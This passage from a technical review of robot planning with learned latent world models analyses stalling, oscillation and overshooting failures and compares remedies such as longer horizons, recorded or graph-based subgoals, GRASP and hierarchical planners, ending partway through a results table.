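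Across the four tasks, stalls make up 56% of the five-action planner's failures and 20% of LeWM's, so a robot that fails to reach the goal often stands still but can't be relied on to do so.

What counts as a stall depends on the task. On Cube, a stall means only that the cube stayed put, and the arm may have been moving the whole time. Push-T gives the clearest evidence of a robot coming to rest, because its stall measure includes the pusher's own position. On Reacher, the movement limit is so tight that an arm trembling by one degree does not count as stalled, so the zero stall counts don't prove that the arm traveled anywhere.

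The two planners are also hard to compare because ten decisions cover 50 actions for the five-action planner and up to 250 for LeWM's. LeWM's planner makes only six decisions per episode on Cube and eight on Two-Room, so the test covers the entire episode. The 0 of 106 result on Two-Room therefore means that every failed agent at some point moved more than 4 units from where it started. An agent that crossed the room and then stood against a wall for the last hundred steps would not count as stalled.

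This difference in the test probably explains only part of the gap. When Liu and colleagues doubled the window for the five-action planner to 20 decisions, or 100 actions, its average share of stalls fell only from 53% to 50%. The rest may come from LeWM's longer planning horizon. Its successes on Push-T and Two-Room suggest that the longer horizon helps it find a way through some detours. The search settings also differ. The five-action planner starts each search from the average recorded action and keeps that plan unless it finds one that scores better, which makes a stall more likely when the average action is close to no movement.

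Executing more actions before replanning could also reduce stalls, because the robot completes a longer movement before the planner can reverse it. Liu and colleagues had LeWM's planner replan after every five actions, but they reported only success rates for this version, not stall counts, so the effect of the replanning interval on stalling is unknown. Success rates hardly changed on Cube (from 16% to 13%) and Push-T (7% both times), and rose on Two-Room (from 17% to 27%) and Reacher (from 66% to 73%).

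Observing a stall is also not enough to identify its cause. Liu and colleagues also tested a controller that makes no predictions and copies actions from the most similar recording. On Push-T, it failed about half as often as the five-action planner, but 59 of its 62 failures were stalls. Planners can also stall without a learned world model. In *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), some planners that predicted with a physics simulator stalled in local minima when Push-T began from difficult positions. MPPI, the CEM-related method that PLDM uses, often avoided touching the block.

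### Runs that end farther away

Singh re-analyzed 50 runs of a LeWM model in Two-Room at a goal offset of 100 steps, of which 37 failed. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began, at a median of 1.41 times the starting distance. In the failed runs, which lasted the full 150 steps allowed, the agent started 71 to 170 units from the goal and finished 115 to 193 units away.

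This fits Singh's finding that moving away from a distant goal can improve the score. But start and end distances do not show the route, so some of these agents may have moved away early and then stopped, which would count as both overshooting and stalling. The 70% figure also comes from one model in one very simple environment and may not hold for other models.

### Wandering

Sakib and colleagues tracked each decision LeWM's planner made. In PointMaze-Medium, with goals 200 steps away and each decision covering 25 steps, only 48% of decisions brought the agent closer to the goal. After 15 decisions, the agent was typically still 28 hops from the goal, down from 34 at the start.

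The robot made almost no net progress in the interior of the maze. At 21 to 30 hops from the goal, the distance fell by an average of 0.05 hops per decision, and at 16 to 20 hops it rose by 0.19. Beyond 30 hops it fell by 0.68, but Sakib and colleagues attribute this to the robot bouncing off the maze's outer corners.

On Two-Room, 33% of decisions ended closer to the goal, and on Push-T 31% did, again with almost no average progress. The rest either left the distance unchanged or increased it. Some of these runs include stalls. In one Two-Room run that Sakib and colleagues illustrate, the agent gets stuck against the dividing wall, and on Push-T the planner often parks the pusher and leaves the block behind.

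Sakib and colleagues also report 673 "stalls" for LeWM in the maze, but they appear to use the word for any decision that brings no progress. An agent that paces up and down a corridor would add to their count, but Liu and colleagues would not call it stalled, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

### Oscillation

A robot can also move back and forth between the same few positions. Suppose an obstacle stands in front of the goal, and the routes around its left and right sides have almost the same score. CEM samples its plans at random, so one search may return the left route and the next the right. If the robot executes only the first step of each plan, its step to the right undoes its step to the left.

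With an exact search, a step to the left would usually make the left route slightly better, so the robot would keep going left. It oscillates between left and right only when search or prediction errors are larger than the gain from one step. Far from the goal, good and bad plans have nearly equal scores, so even small errors are large enough. A robot that gets strictly closer to the goal with every move cannot oscillate, because returning to an earlier position would increase its distance from the goal.

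A robot can also stall when its options are nearly equal. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot in a grid world with two possible first steps that score nearly the same, and a small penalty for changing velocity. At every replan, waiting a moment longer scores slightly better than setting out, so the robot keeps planning and never moves. The example shows that this can happen in principle, but it doesn't involve a learned world model.

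Few studies directly measure oscillation in planners with learned world models. Liu and colleagues count stalls, Singh compares start and end points, and Sakib and colleagues measure changes in distance. None reports how often a robot reverses direction.

### Approaching without arriving

The closest measurement is of a robot that approaches a goal and then stays just short of it. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a network to propose and refine plans using LeWM's frozen world model. Each plan had five blocks of five actions. On Push-T, with goals 25 actions away, they compared executing the whole plan with replanning after every block.

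| Planner | Success when executing the whole plan | Success when replanning after every block |
|---|---|---|
| Network with its original training score | 88% | 52% |
| CEM | 90% | 34% |
| Network with the corrected training score | 88% | 94% |

Replanning more often hurt performance, although it should help. Bansal and colleagues traced this to the original training score, which put most weight on the distance to the goal at the end of the plan. If the goal is only one block away, a plan that arrives after one block scores about the same as a plan that arrives after five. In one such pair, both plans ended at a distance of 0.014, but after the first block one was already at 0.015 and the other was still at 0.090. A robot that executes only the first block and replans gets a new five-block deadline each time, so it can keep postponing its arrival, which Bansal and colleagues call "horizon-reset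 procrastination".

They also calculated where the robot ends up. If D is the latent distance to the goal at one replan, the distance at the next is approximately

D_next = 0.579 D + 0.041

The distance shrinks to 0.041 / (1 − 0.579), or about 0.097, and then stays there. Success remained near 50% whether the robot had 50, 100 or 200 actions. When the team retrained the network to arrive as soon as the recorded run did, the final distance fell to about 0.04 and frequent replanning became harmless.

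Bansal and colleagues fitted this formula only to their own network. The drop for CEM is consistent with the same explanation, since LeWM's score also depends only on the last predicted state, but they did not test this separately. The goals were also nearby, so a robot can fail this way even when a single plan would reach the goal.

Frequent replanning is not always harmful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, tested a different planner on a short-range version of Push-T. It solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 16.8 when it replanned every four steps. Replanning every four steps with four times as many search rounds solved 34.2, so part of the benefit came from the additional searching.

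This planner may avoid postponing its arrival because it keeps the rest of the previous plan among its candidates, and because its score includes the average error along the plan, which rewards early progress. An experiment by Bansal and colleagues supports the second explanation. When they removed a term for the distance along the way from their original training score, success with frequent replanning fell to 18%. But the planner that Zhang and colleagues tested predicts the positions of the pusher and the block instead of latent states, so the comparison is only suggestive.

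Engineers have simple ways to keep a robot on one route. Alrasheed and colleagues start each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. *Approximating Global Contact-Implicit MPC via Sampling and Local Complementarity* (2025) adds hysteresis, a rule that keeps the controller in its current mode unless another has a clearly lower cost. The modes include working in contact with an object and moving freely to a new position. These methods reduce switching, but they do not make the score better at identifying the right route, and they can keep a robot on a bad one longer.

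### Hazards of a wandering or stopped robot

A robot that wanders or overshoots can collide with things. The planner's score discourages a collision only if the collision makes the predicted image less like the goal image. A failed attempt can also leave objects out of place. In 65 of its 108 failures on Cube, LeWM's planner moved the cube by more than 1 cm without getting it to the target. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot that moved a glass near the edge of a table could knock it off.

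Standing still avoids some of these collisions, but whether it is safe depends on what the robot was doing when it stopped. An arm that stalls while carrying a load has to keep holding it, and anyone underneath remains in danger. An arm that stalls while touching something may keep pressing on it, because many arms have a low-level controller that holds the last commanded position. If that position lies slightly inside the object, the motors keep pushing even though the planner commands no further movement. A drone must keep its rotors running to stay in place.

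Objects can also keep moving after the robot stops. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the T-shaped block traveled in their simulator in the second after the pusher received a command to hold its position. The block moved 4.6 pixels on the normal table and 38 to 130 pixels on more slippery tables, up to about a quarter of the table's width.

A stalled robot is still switched on, and its planner runs a new search every cycle. If someone moves an object or bumps the arm, perhaps while reaching in to help a robot that looks inactive, the next image may lead to a different plan, and the robot can start moving again without warning. On the parabolic track that Liu and colleagues analyzed, the robot at s = −1 never moves by itself. If someone pushes it to s = 0, every further step along the track lowers the score, and the robot continues to the goal.

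A stopped robot can also get in the way, as driverless cars did in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A fire at a power substation cut electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's cars stopped abruptly without crossing intersections, while others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service until the next day. The company said that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions (Friedman, 2025, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*).

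These cars use other planners and stopped for reasons other than a distant goal image, so the case is evidence only about the consequences of stopping. Stopping is often the cautious choice for a single car on an empty street, but many cars stopping at once can block roads that other people need. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed to the danger of robotaxis losing contact with the remote staff who assist them. An earthquake, flood or fire could stop hundreds of cars just when emergency crews need clear roads.

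In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

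## Reaching distant goals with the same world model

To reach distant goals without changing the encoder or predictor, researchers have lengthened the planning horizon, improved the search, given the planner nearer targets, and replaced the latent distance with a score that better reflects how much of the route remains. The gains from these methods range from a few percentage points to more than seventy.

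### Longer horizons, replanning and expert subgoals

Alrasheed and colleagues compared several of these changes on 16 Metaworld tasks, with 20 episodes per task. The planner received an image of the completed task, taken from the end of an expert's run of the same episode, and had up to 100 control steps to reach that state. In the most basic version, "pure imagination", the planner received no camera images after the first and based every later plan on its own predictions.

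| Planning horizon | New image after every step | Target | Predictions per decision | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | no | final image | 1,500 | 23% |
| 5 steps | yes | final image | 1,500 | 30% |
| 30 steps | no | final image | 9,000 | 36% |
| 30 steps | yes | final image | 1,530 | 47% |
| 30 steps | yes | final image | 9,000 | 52% |
| 5 steps | yes | expert's image 5 steps ahead | 1,500 | 76% |

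New camera images raised success by 7 percentage points at the short horizon and by 16 points at the long one. A 30-step plan covers most of a typical task, so the score is more informative and an accurate starting point helps more.

The 47% result is the fairest test of a longer horizon, because the planner that achieved it made about as many predictions per decision as the five-step planner. To keep the number of predictions similar, it considered only 17 candidate plans per round instead of 100. Even so, of the 62 episodes where only one of the two planners succeeded, the longer-horizon planner succeeded in 57.

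The longer horizon helped less when the goal image came from another episode of the same task, where the objects could be in different positions. Success rose from 25% to 32%, with seven tasks improving and five getting worse. This test is more realistic, since a person rarely has a picture of the exact outcome the robot should produce.

Nearby subgoals helped most. At each step, the team found the frame in the expert's run that looked most like the current image and used the frame five control steps later as the target. Compared with aiming at the final image, this turned 146 failures into successes and caused no new failures. The learned predictor was essential, since in an earlier comparison on four of the tasks, an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes. But the subgoals came from an expert that had already solved the same episode, and Alrasheed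 and colleagues describe getting them any other way as an open problem.

They also replaced the random search with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The VLA proposed eight action sequences at each step, and the world model picked the one whose predicted states came closest to the expert's subgoal. Success rose from 65% for the VLA alone to 77%. On close variants of the training tasks, it rose from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or movements, it stayed below 10% because the world model could only choose among the VLA's proposals, which were rarely good.

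### Long plans and the search problem

In a different test, success was much lower at a longer horizon. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, used DINO-WM-style world models to plan whole routes on Push-T without replanning. They compared CEM with gradient descent and their own GRASP (Gradient RelAxed Stochastic Planner). Each success rate comes from 500 trials, and the times are medians over successful trials.

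| Planning horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP | CEM time | GRASP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 35 s | 9 s |
| 50 steps | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% | 96 s | 15 s |
| 60 steps | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% | 83 s | 49 s |
| 70 steps | 7.8% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 156 s | 80 s |
| 80 steps | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 132 s | 59 s |

CEM did not have this trouble with short plans. It succeeded in every Push-T trial at a horizon of 10 steps and in 76% of trials at 30 steps. In two navigation tasks, it succeeded in every trial at 30 steps.

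Gradient descent makes use of the fact that the world model is a neural network. A program can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the final latent distance, and then adjust all the actions at once to reduce it. The difficulty is that the first action affects the final state only through every prediction in between. Psenka and colleagues analyze this for a simple linear system, in which the next state is *As* + *Ba* for state *s* and action *a*. They show that the largest curvature of the cost is at least

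2μ² |λ|^(2(T − 1))

Here T is the number of steps, λ (larger than 1 in size) is the factor by which the system amplifies a disturbance at each step, and μ is how strongly an action can cause that disturbance. If λ is 1.1, the power of λ is about 1,700 for a 40-step plan and about 3.5 million for an 80-step plan. When the objective function is this steep, the program can make only tiny adjustments without overshooting.

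### How GRASP works

GRASP breaks this chain of predictions by treating the states along the route as unknowns too. It runs as follows.

1. The program guesses a route. It places one latent state per step along the straight line from the current state to the goal, adds some noise, and sets every action to zero. These are "virtual states", because no sequence of actions has produced them yet.
2. The predictor takes each virtual state and its action and predicts the next state. No prediction depends on an earlier one, so all of them can run in parallel.
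3. The program calculates a cost L with two parts:

   L = Σ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² + γ Σ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − g‖²

F is the predictor, sₜ and aₜ are the virtual state and action at step t, and g is the encoded goal. The first sum measures the gaps in the route and is zero only if each action leads exactly to the next virtual state. The second sum pulls every prediction toward the goal, with strength γ.
4. The program adjusts the actions and virtual states to reduce L, but ignores how L depends on the state that goes *into* the predictor. Neural networks can be sensitive to tiny input changes, so the program could otherwise find a physically meaningless change that makes the predictor output the goal from almost anywhere.
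5. It adds random noise to the virtual states, which can free the route from a bad arrangement, such as a straight line through a wall.
6. Every 100 rounds, it predicts the whole route in sequence from the robot's actual state and improves the actions with a short phase of ordinary gradient descent.

In the linear example, treating the states as unknowns keeps the curvature below a limit that does not grow with the length of the plan. But Psenka and colleagues prove that a cost function that ignores the predictor's sensitivity to its input state, as in step 4, cannot guarantee that the best-scoring route is physically possible. Step 6 compensates for this, and without it success at a horizon of 40 steps falls from 59% to 1.6%. Removing only the noise lowers success to 54.8%, and removing only the precaution in step 4 lowers it to 46.6%.

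The second sum in L is greedy because it rewards every step for being close to the goal. In the linear example, the method without noise settles on the greedy route. On Push-T it can find detours, but it still fails in about 90% of trials at a horizon of 80 steps. For plans of up to 40 steps, CEM usually succeeds at least as often, and GRASP's main advantage is speed.

The success rates may also overstate real performance, because Psenka and colleagues measured success "under the learned world model". If this means they judged the plans by the model's own predictions, prediction errors did not count against any method, and a robot that executed the plans would probably do worse.

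### When a longer horizon helps

The two sets of results are compatible because a longer horizon changed something different in each. On Metaworld, the goals stayed fixed while the horizon grew from 5 to 30 steps, so each plan covered more of the route. On Push-T, the plan had to cover the whole route at every horizon, and the goals were probably farther away at the longer ones. Lengthening the plan on Push-T therefore didn't make the score more informative, and the search had to find more actions that worked.

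The Metaworld planner also replanned after executing only the first control step of each plan, so later mistakes did little harm, whereas the Push-T plans had to be right to the end. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because the longer horizon also helped on Metaworld in pure imagination.

The number of values in a plan doesn't explain it either. A 30-step Metaworld plan contains 240 numbers, because each step has two actions of four numbers each, while an 80-step Push-T plan contains only 160. According to the analysis by He and colleagues, it also matters how far from the best plan the score still gives a useful signal. On Metaworld, many imperfect plans still bring the arm closer to its target. On Push-T, a plan that narrowly misses the block doesn't move it, so an almost correct plan may score no better than a poor one.

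Faster prediction makes it easier to search for long plans because the planner can evaluate more candidates in the same time, but it may require a new predictor. In *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor that outputs many future states at once. Planning with it was on average more than three times as fast as with LeWM.

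### Targets from a similar recording

A planner can also keep its short horizon if something supplies it with nearby targets. The recordings that people use to train a world model already contain many routes, and Liu and colleagues use them for this purpose in a method called Anchored Planning. Before each short plan, the program does the following:

1. It searches the recordings for two frames, *h* steps apart in the same recording, of which the earlier looks like the current camera image and the later looks like the goal image.
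2. It takes the frame five steps after the earlier one as the target.
3. CEM looks for five actions whose predicted result is closest to this target.
4. The robot executes them, and the program searches the recordings again.

The number *h* starts at the goal offset and shrinks as the robot acts, but never below five. To compare a recording with the current situation, the program uses three quantities: the starting latent state, the final latent state and the difference between them. It computes

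d = ‖ [ (zₜ, z_g, z_g − zₜ) − (zₛ, zₛ₊ₕ, zₛ₊ₕ − zₛ) ] / σ ‖²

where zₜ and z_g are the encoded current and goal images, zₛ and zₛ₊ₕ are the two encoded frames from the recording, and σ is the usual spread of each number across the recordings. The recording with the smallest d supplies the target.

This lets the planner handle detours. If the recorded route first leads away from the goal, the target does too, so the planner's score now improves when the robot starts along the detour. The table compares three planners that use the same LeWM networks, with 128 attempts per task.

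| Task | Goal offset | Five-action CEM, final goal | LeWM's own planner, final goal | Five-action CEM, recorded target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 150 | 7.0% | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Push-T | 140 | 2.3% | 7.0% | 69.5% |
| Reacher | 150 | 25.8% | 66.4% | 75.8% |
| Two-Room | 100 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 46.9% |
| Mean | | 9.2% | 26.6% | 59.8% |

Two rounds of CEM aimed at a recorded target beat thirty rounds aimed at the final goal on every task. The target works best when it is close, but not as close as possible. The mean rose to 69.9% when the target was three steps ahead in the recording and fell to 43.0% when it was one step ahead.

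Much of the success is due to the recordings. Liu and colleagues tested a copying controller that averaged 83.0%, more than CEM with recorded targets, although the controller had the advantage of access to the recorded actions. When the world model chose among the actions from the eight best-matching recordings, the average was almost the same, at 83.8%.

The world model mattered more when the robot's situation differed from the recording. In a second test, the robot first executed five unrelated actions, which moved it away from its usual start. Copying then succeeded in 65.6% of trials, and choosing with the world model succeeded in 72.3%. The difference was largest on Push-T, where copying succeeded in 18.0% of trials and choosing with the world model in 47.7%. In that task, a small displacement can make a copied push miss the block.

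Anchored Planning must be given the goal offset, which is an important weakness because a person who supplies a goal image would not normally know how many steps away the goal is. The offset was available in these tests because the start and goal came from the same held-out recording. When Sakib and colleagues supplied offsets that were wrong by a factor of two or three, success fell from 80% to as little as 11% on PointMaze-Medium and from 97% to as little as 2% on Two-Room.

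The method also needs a single recording that resembles the whole remaining route. In PointMaze-Large, with goals 400 steps away, it succeeded in only 18% of trials even with the correct offset.

### Shortest paths through many recordings

Sakib and colleagues propose a method called Graph Anchors, which avoids both problems by combining pieces of different recordings. It searches the same kind of graph as their ranking test uses for the shortest path to the goal, much as a navigation app searches a road network.

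1. The program takes one frame from every five environment steps of the recordings and encodes it.
2. It links each frame to the next one in the same recording. It also links each frame to as many as ten others with similar latent states, provided that their latent distance is smaller than that of a typical five-step move.
3. It finds the frames that most resemble the current image and the goal image, and computes the shortest path between them.
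4. It takes the frame six links ahead on this path as the target, or "anchor".
5. CEM looks for a 50-step plan that passes as close as possible to the anchor at any point. The robot executes the first 25 steps, and the program chooses a new anchor.

Scoring a plan by its closest approach to an anchor instead of its final state lets the robot pass through the anchor without stopping there. The links use latent distance only between very similar images, where it is reliable. The team checked all 994,834 links between similar frames in PointMaze-Medium and found none that crossed a wall.

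The path also gives the planner a measure of progress that accounts for detours. Let d(x, g) be the number of links on the shortest path from state x to goal g, and let a be an anchor on that path. If the robot reaches a state y that is closer to the anchor than x, then

d(y, g) ≤ d(y, a) + d(a, g) < d(x, a) + d(a, g) = d(x, g)

Every move that brings the robot closer to the anchor, counted in links, therefore also brings it closer to the goal. But the planner may fail to get closer to the anchor, because it still uses latent distance to approach it. The share of decisions that ended closer to the goal rose from 48% to 72% on PointMaze-Medium and from 33% to 74% on Two-Room.

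| Task and goal offset | LeWM, final goal | Graph Anchors, navigation setting | Graph Anchors, contact setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Medium, 200 | 13% | 85% | 94% |
| PointMaze-Large, 400 | 8% | 87% | 13% |
| Two-Room, 75 | 31% | 93% | 100% |
| Push-T, 150 | 5% | 30% | 71% |
| Reacher, 150 | 60% | 68% | 54% |

The contact setting exists because a path can be impossible to follow when the robot has to move an object. On Push-T, two frames from different recordings can look alike because the pusher is in the same place, even though the block is not. A typical jump between recordings moved the block by 22 pixels without any push. In the contact setting, each jump counts as three links instead of one, so the path stays within one recording for longer. The setting also places the anchor only two links ahead.

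Neither setting works on every task, so someone has to pick the one that suits the task at hand. On PointMaze-Large, the navigation setting reached 76% and the contact setting 13% with the same retrained world model.

On PointMaze-Medium, changing only the target raised success from 12% to 85%, while scoring by closest approach without changing the target gave 9%. Removing the links between different recordings cut success from 86% to 6%, so most of these routes depended on combining recordings. The recordings did not need to show expert behavior, since a graph built from random movements reached 90% success.

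Nearer targets help only if the planner can reach them. On Two-Room, anchors raised PLDM's success rate from 50% to 97%. On PointMaze-Medium, PLDM succeeded only 4% of the time even with anchors, because it could not reliably reach a target six links away.

Sakib and colleagues also reproduced NGC, a related method from another team that links 5,000 recorded frames and scores each plan by the length of the shortest path from its predicted end state to the goal. NGC reached every goal on PointMaze-Medium at 200 steps, more than Graph Anchors did, but only 11% on Push-T at 150 steps. About two thirds of the links on its Push-T paths moved the block by more than 15 pixels in a way that no recorded push could explain.

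### Scores that estimate the remaining steps

NGC measures the remaining route with a graph, but a network can also learn to estimate the route's length. If a score gave the exact minimum number of steps to the goal, no state except the goal would be a local minimum, because the first action of a shortest route reduces that number by one. Even a planner that looks one step ahead would then reach the goal, if its predictions were accurate and its search was good.

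Singh trained a small network to approximate such a score for Two-Room. The network takes two latent states and estimates how many steps apart they are. It is trained on pairs of frames from the same recording, with the number of frames between them as the correct answer, so nobody has to label positions. CEM then minimizes the estimated number of steps to the goal.

For comparison, Singh tested a simpler score that computes the agent's position from the latent state with a linear formula and measures the straight-line distance to the goal. Each result in the table comes from 50 goals.

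| World model and goal offset | Latent distance | Straight-line distance | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced LeWM, 25 steps | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Reproduced LeWM, 100 steps | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Original team's LeWM, 100 steps | 14% | 70% | 34% |

With the reproduced model, the learned score did as well on distant goals as on nearby ones. Using it, the agent still reached 92% of the distant goals when it had only 50 steps instead of 150. For two positions the same straight-line distance apart, the network's estimate was on average 24% higher if the wall lay between them. The straight-line score ignores the wall, which probably explains why it did slightly worse.

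With the original team's model, the order reversed. Singh traces this to the difference between real and predicted latent states. The network learned from encoded images, but during planning it has to judge states that the predictor produces. This difference increased its average error by 3% in the reproduced model and by 74% in the original, whose predictions are less accurate.

Training the network on predicted states as well reduced this increase to 11%. The 34% in the table was measured after that correction. The corrected network's average error on predicted states was 8.2 steps, lower than the 12.9 steps of the network that reached 98% with the reproduced model, so average error can't fully explain the failure. CEM searches for plans with unusually low scores, so a few large underestimates may lead it to choose bad plans even when the average error is low. A linear formula is less likely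 to produce such underestimates.

The evidence for the learned score comes from one simple environment, and two features of the test favor the score. The recordings are at most 101 frames long, so the network never learned to estimate distances over 100 steps, and the most distant goals were just within that range. The estimate is also the same in both directions, which suits an agent that can walk back the way it came but would be wrong for actions that are easy to do and hard to undo, such as knocking over a stack of blocks.

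Another approach is to train the encoder so that latent distance approximates a value function, here the number of steps needed to reach the goal. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*. Their best version allows the distance from A to B to differ from the distance from B to A. On a task with a wall and a door, it succeeded in 71% of trials, compared with 55% for a standard JEPA model. The method requires a new encoder and predictor, so these results don't show what an existing world model can do.

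Destrade and colleagues expect their value function to be least accurate far from the goal. Training includes few pairs of states and goals that are so far apart, and the value changes so little from one step to the next that errors can easily hide the difference. They suggest a hierarchy of representations to deal with this.

### Costs and requirements

The methods differ in what someone must supply before the robot can use them.

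| Method | Data or information | Extra training | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | none | none | six times as many predictions for 30 steps instead of 5, with the same search |
| GRASP | none | none | usually less time than CEM on long plans, but needs gradients from the world model |
| Expert subgoals | a successful run of the same episode | none | no extra predictions |
| Anchored Planning | 8,000 to 16,688 recordings per task, and the goal offset | none | 63% to 86% as many predictions as LeWM's planner on three tasks, 127% on Reacher |
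| Graph Anchors | recordings that together cover the route, and a choice of setting | none | 51 seconds to build a graph of 199,000 frames, then about 0.06 seconds per decision |
| Estimated steps | recordings with many pairs of frames | a small network | all experiments ran on a four-core laptop without a graphics card |
| Value-shaped latent states | recordings that cover the environment | a new encoder and predictor | full training of the world model |

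The largest gains come from methods that use recordings, but the planner may need only a few of them. Anchored Planning averaged 56.6% with 10% of its recordings, compared with 59.8% with the full set. Graph Anchors reached 63% of the goals on PointMaze-Medium with 1% of its recordings. The recordings also don't have to come from the world model's training data. Graph Anchors did equally well on PointMaze-Large with a separate set.

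A planner that has a route can still fail if it can't carry out one of the steps. On Cube, the contact setting of Graph Anchors raised success only from 19% to 39%. In 15 of the 40 failures that Sakib and colleagues examined with the navigation setting, the arm never touched the cube. The recordings showed where the arm should go, but the planner still had to find the precise movements for a grasp. All these results come from simulators, and such contact errors could be more common on a real robot.

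## Hierarchical planners that set their own subgoals

A planner that retrieves subgoals from recordings can keep its short horizon, but only where the recordings cover the route. A hierarchical planner generates its own subgoals. Its upper level searches for a route to the goal in a few large steps and passes the first stop to a lower level, which plans the basic actions. Three such planners appeared in 2026: HWM in April, H-JEPA in October and RS-JEPA in November. Each reached goals that a flat planner built on the same kind of world model could not reach. But in one experiment, adding an upper level made a working planner worse.

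### How HWM plans at two time scales

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Wancong Zhang, Basile Terver, Artem Zholus and colleagues, 2026) introduces HWM, which adds a second, higher-level predictor to an existing world model. Both predictors use the same encoder and latent space, so the higher-level predictor's output can serve directly as a target for the lower-level one.

For their robot arm, the team trained the lower predictor with the V-JEPA 2-AC recipe, on about 130 hours of unlabeled robot recordings. They trained the upper predictor on the same recordings as follows:

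1. The program takes a segment of up to four seconds and picks three "waypoints": the start, the end and a random moment in between.
2. A network called the action encoder compresses all the movements between one waypoint and the next into four numbers, a "macro-action".
3. The upper predictor receives the latent state at a waypoint and the macro-action that follows, and predicts the latent state at the next waypoint.

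The action encoder and the upper predictor learn the macro-actions together, without hand-written definitions, so the four numbers in each macro-action come to encode whatever helps predict the next waypoint.

When the robot has a goal image, one planning cycle runs like this:

1. The upper level uses CEM to find a sequence of macro-actions l₁, …, l_H whose final predicted state is closest to the goal. It minimizes

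   E₂ = ‖ z_g − F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z) ‖₁

   where F₂ is the upper predictor, z the current latent state and z_g the encoded goal.
2. The predicted state after the first macro-action of the best sequence becomes the subgoal, z̃₁.
3. The lower level uses CEM to find basic actions a₁, …, a_h that lead to the subgoal. It minimizes

   E₁ = ‖ z̃₁ − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z) ‖₁

   where F₁ is the lower predictor.
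4. The arm executes the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and both levels plan again.

This can get the robot through a detour because E₂ scores only the end of the coarse route. A plan of two macro-actions can first take the gripper to the cup and then carry the cup to its destination, and E₂ doesn't penalize the first half for moving away from the goal image. The lower level then aims for a state with the gripper at the cup, which it can approach with simple greedy movements. Like any planner that scores by latent distance, the upper level can still stall if a detour is longer than its horizon, but its horizon covers much more time.

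Making fewer predictions also reduces accumulated error. To look two seconds ahead, the lower predictor needs up to 16 steps, while the upper one needs only one. The lower predictor was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper one was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds.

The hierarchical search also requires fewer predictions. According to the published settings, the arm's upper level evaluates 3,000 candidates in each of 15 rounds and its lower level evaluates 800 in each of 5 rounds, with two predictions per candidate. That makes 98,000 predictions per cycle, compared with 216,000 for the flat planner, which looked six steps ahead in the same tests.

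A basic action has physical limits, but a macro-action can be any four numbers, including ones that match no real movement. HWM therefore stores 4,096 macro-actions from training, starts its search around their average and cuts off extreme values. Four numbers per macro-action worked best for the arm. With too few, the upper level couldn't find a valid route, while with too many, it found valid routes whose first subgoal itself required a detour, which the lower level couldn't make.

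The team also tried describing each stretch of movement by the gripper's net displacement, but the resulting plans matched expert movements less well. A likely reason is that net displacement doesn't capture detours. For example, a gripper that goes down to an object and comes back up has almost no net displacement.

### Pick-and-place from a single goal image

In tests on a real Franka arm, the planner received one goal image and no subgoals. The flat planner had the same design and training data as HWM's lower level.

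| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, flat | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place with a cup | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Pick-and-place with a box | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Opening and closing drawers | 10 of 35 (about 30%) | 25 of 35 (about 70%) |

All ten of the flat planner's successes came from two of the seven drawer tasks. A straight push or pull was enough for those two, but other drawer tasks required a detour, such as moving down before moving sideways.

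The trials were only partly independent, because the team ran each combination of start and goal five times and usually got the same outcome. The flat planner had the same result all five times in every combination, and HWM did in 21 of 27. The 50 cup trials are therefore closer to a test of ten situations, and HWM failed all five trials in two of them. Another set of ten situations could give a noticeably different success rate.

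In an appendix experiment, the team gave the flat planner one extra image for each task, showing the gripper at the point where it should grasp the object. With this subgoal, the flat planner succeeded in 80% of trials with each object, the cup and the box, as did HWM with the same image. The lower-level world model could therefore already predict and control the movements, and the flat planner's 0% success rate without the image came from the missing intermediate target. HWM's own subgoals recovered most of this performance, but its success rate was still 10 percentage points lower for the cup and 20 points lower for the box than with the subgoals people chose.

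HWM's remaining failures came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses. Its subgoals are coarse predictions, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* suggests they can lose details that a precise grasp requires.

The team also tested three robot policies that choose movements without searching. The best, π₀.₅-DROID, succeeded in 68% of cup trials and 36% of box trials. The comparison with HWM is only a rough one because π₀.₅-DROID received a written instruction instead of a goal image and used an extra wrist camera. It has no drawer results because Octo, another of the policies, broke the drawer during its own test.

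### Push-T and mazes

In simulation, the team added an upper level to DINO-WM for Push-T and to PLDM for mazes. The test mazes had layouts that were not in the training data. Distances are the lengths of the shortest paths, measured in grid cells.

| Task | Distance to the goal | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
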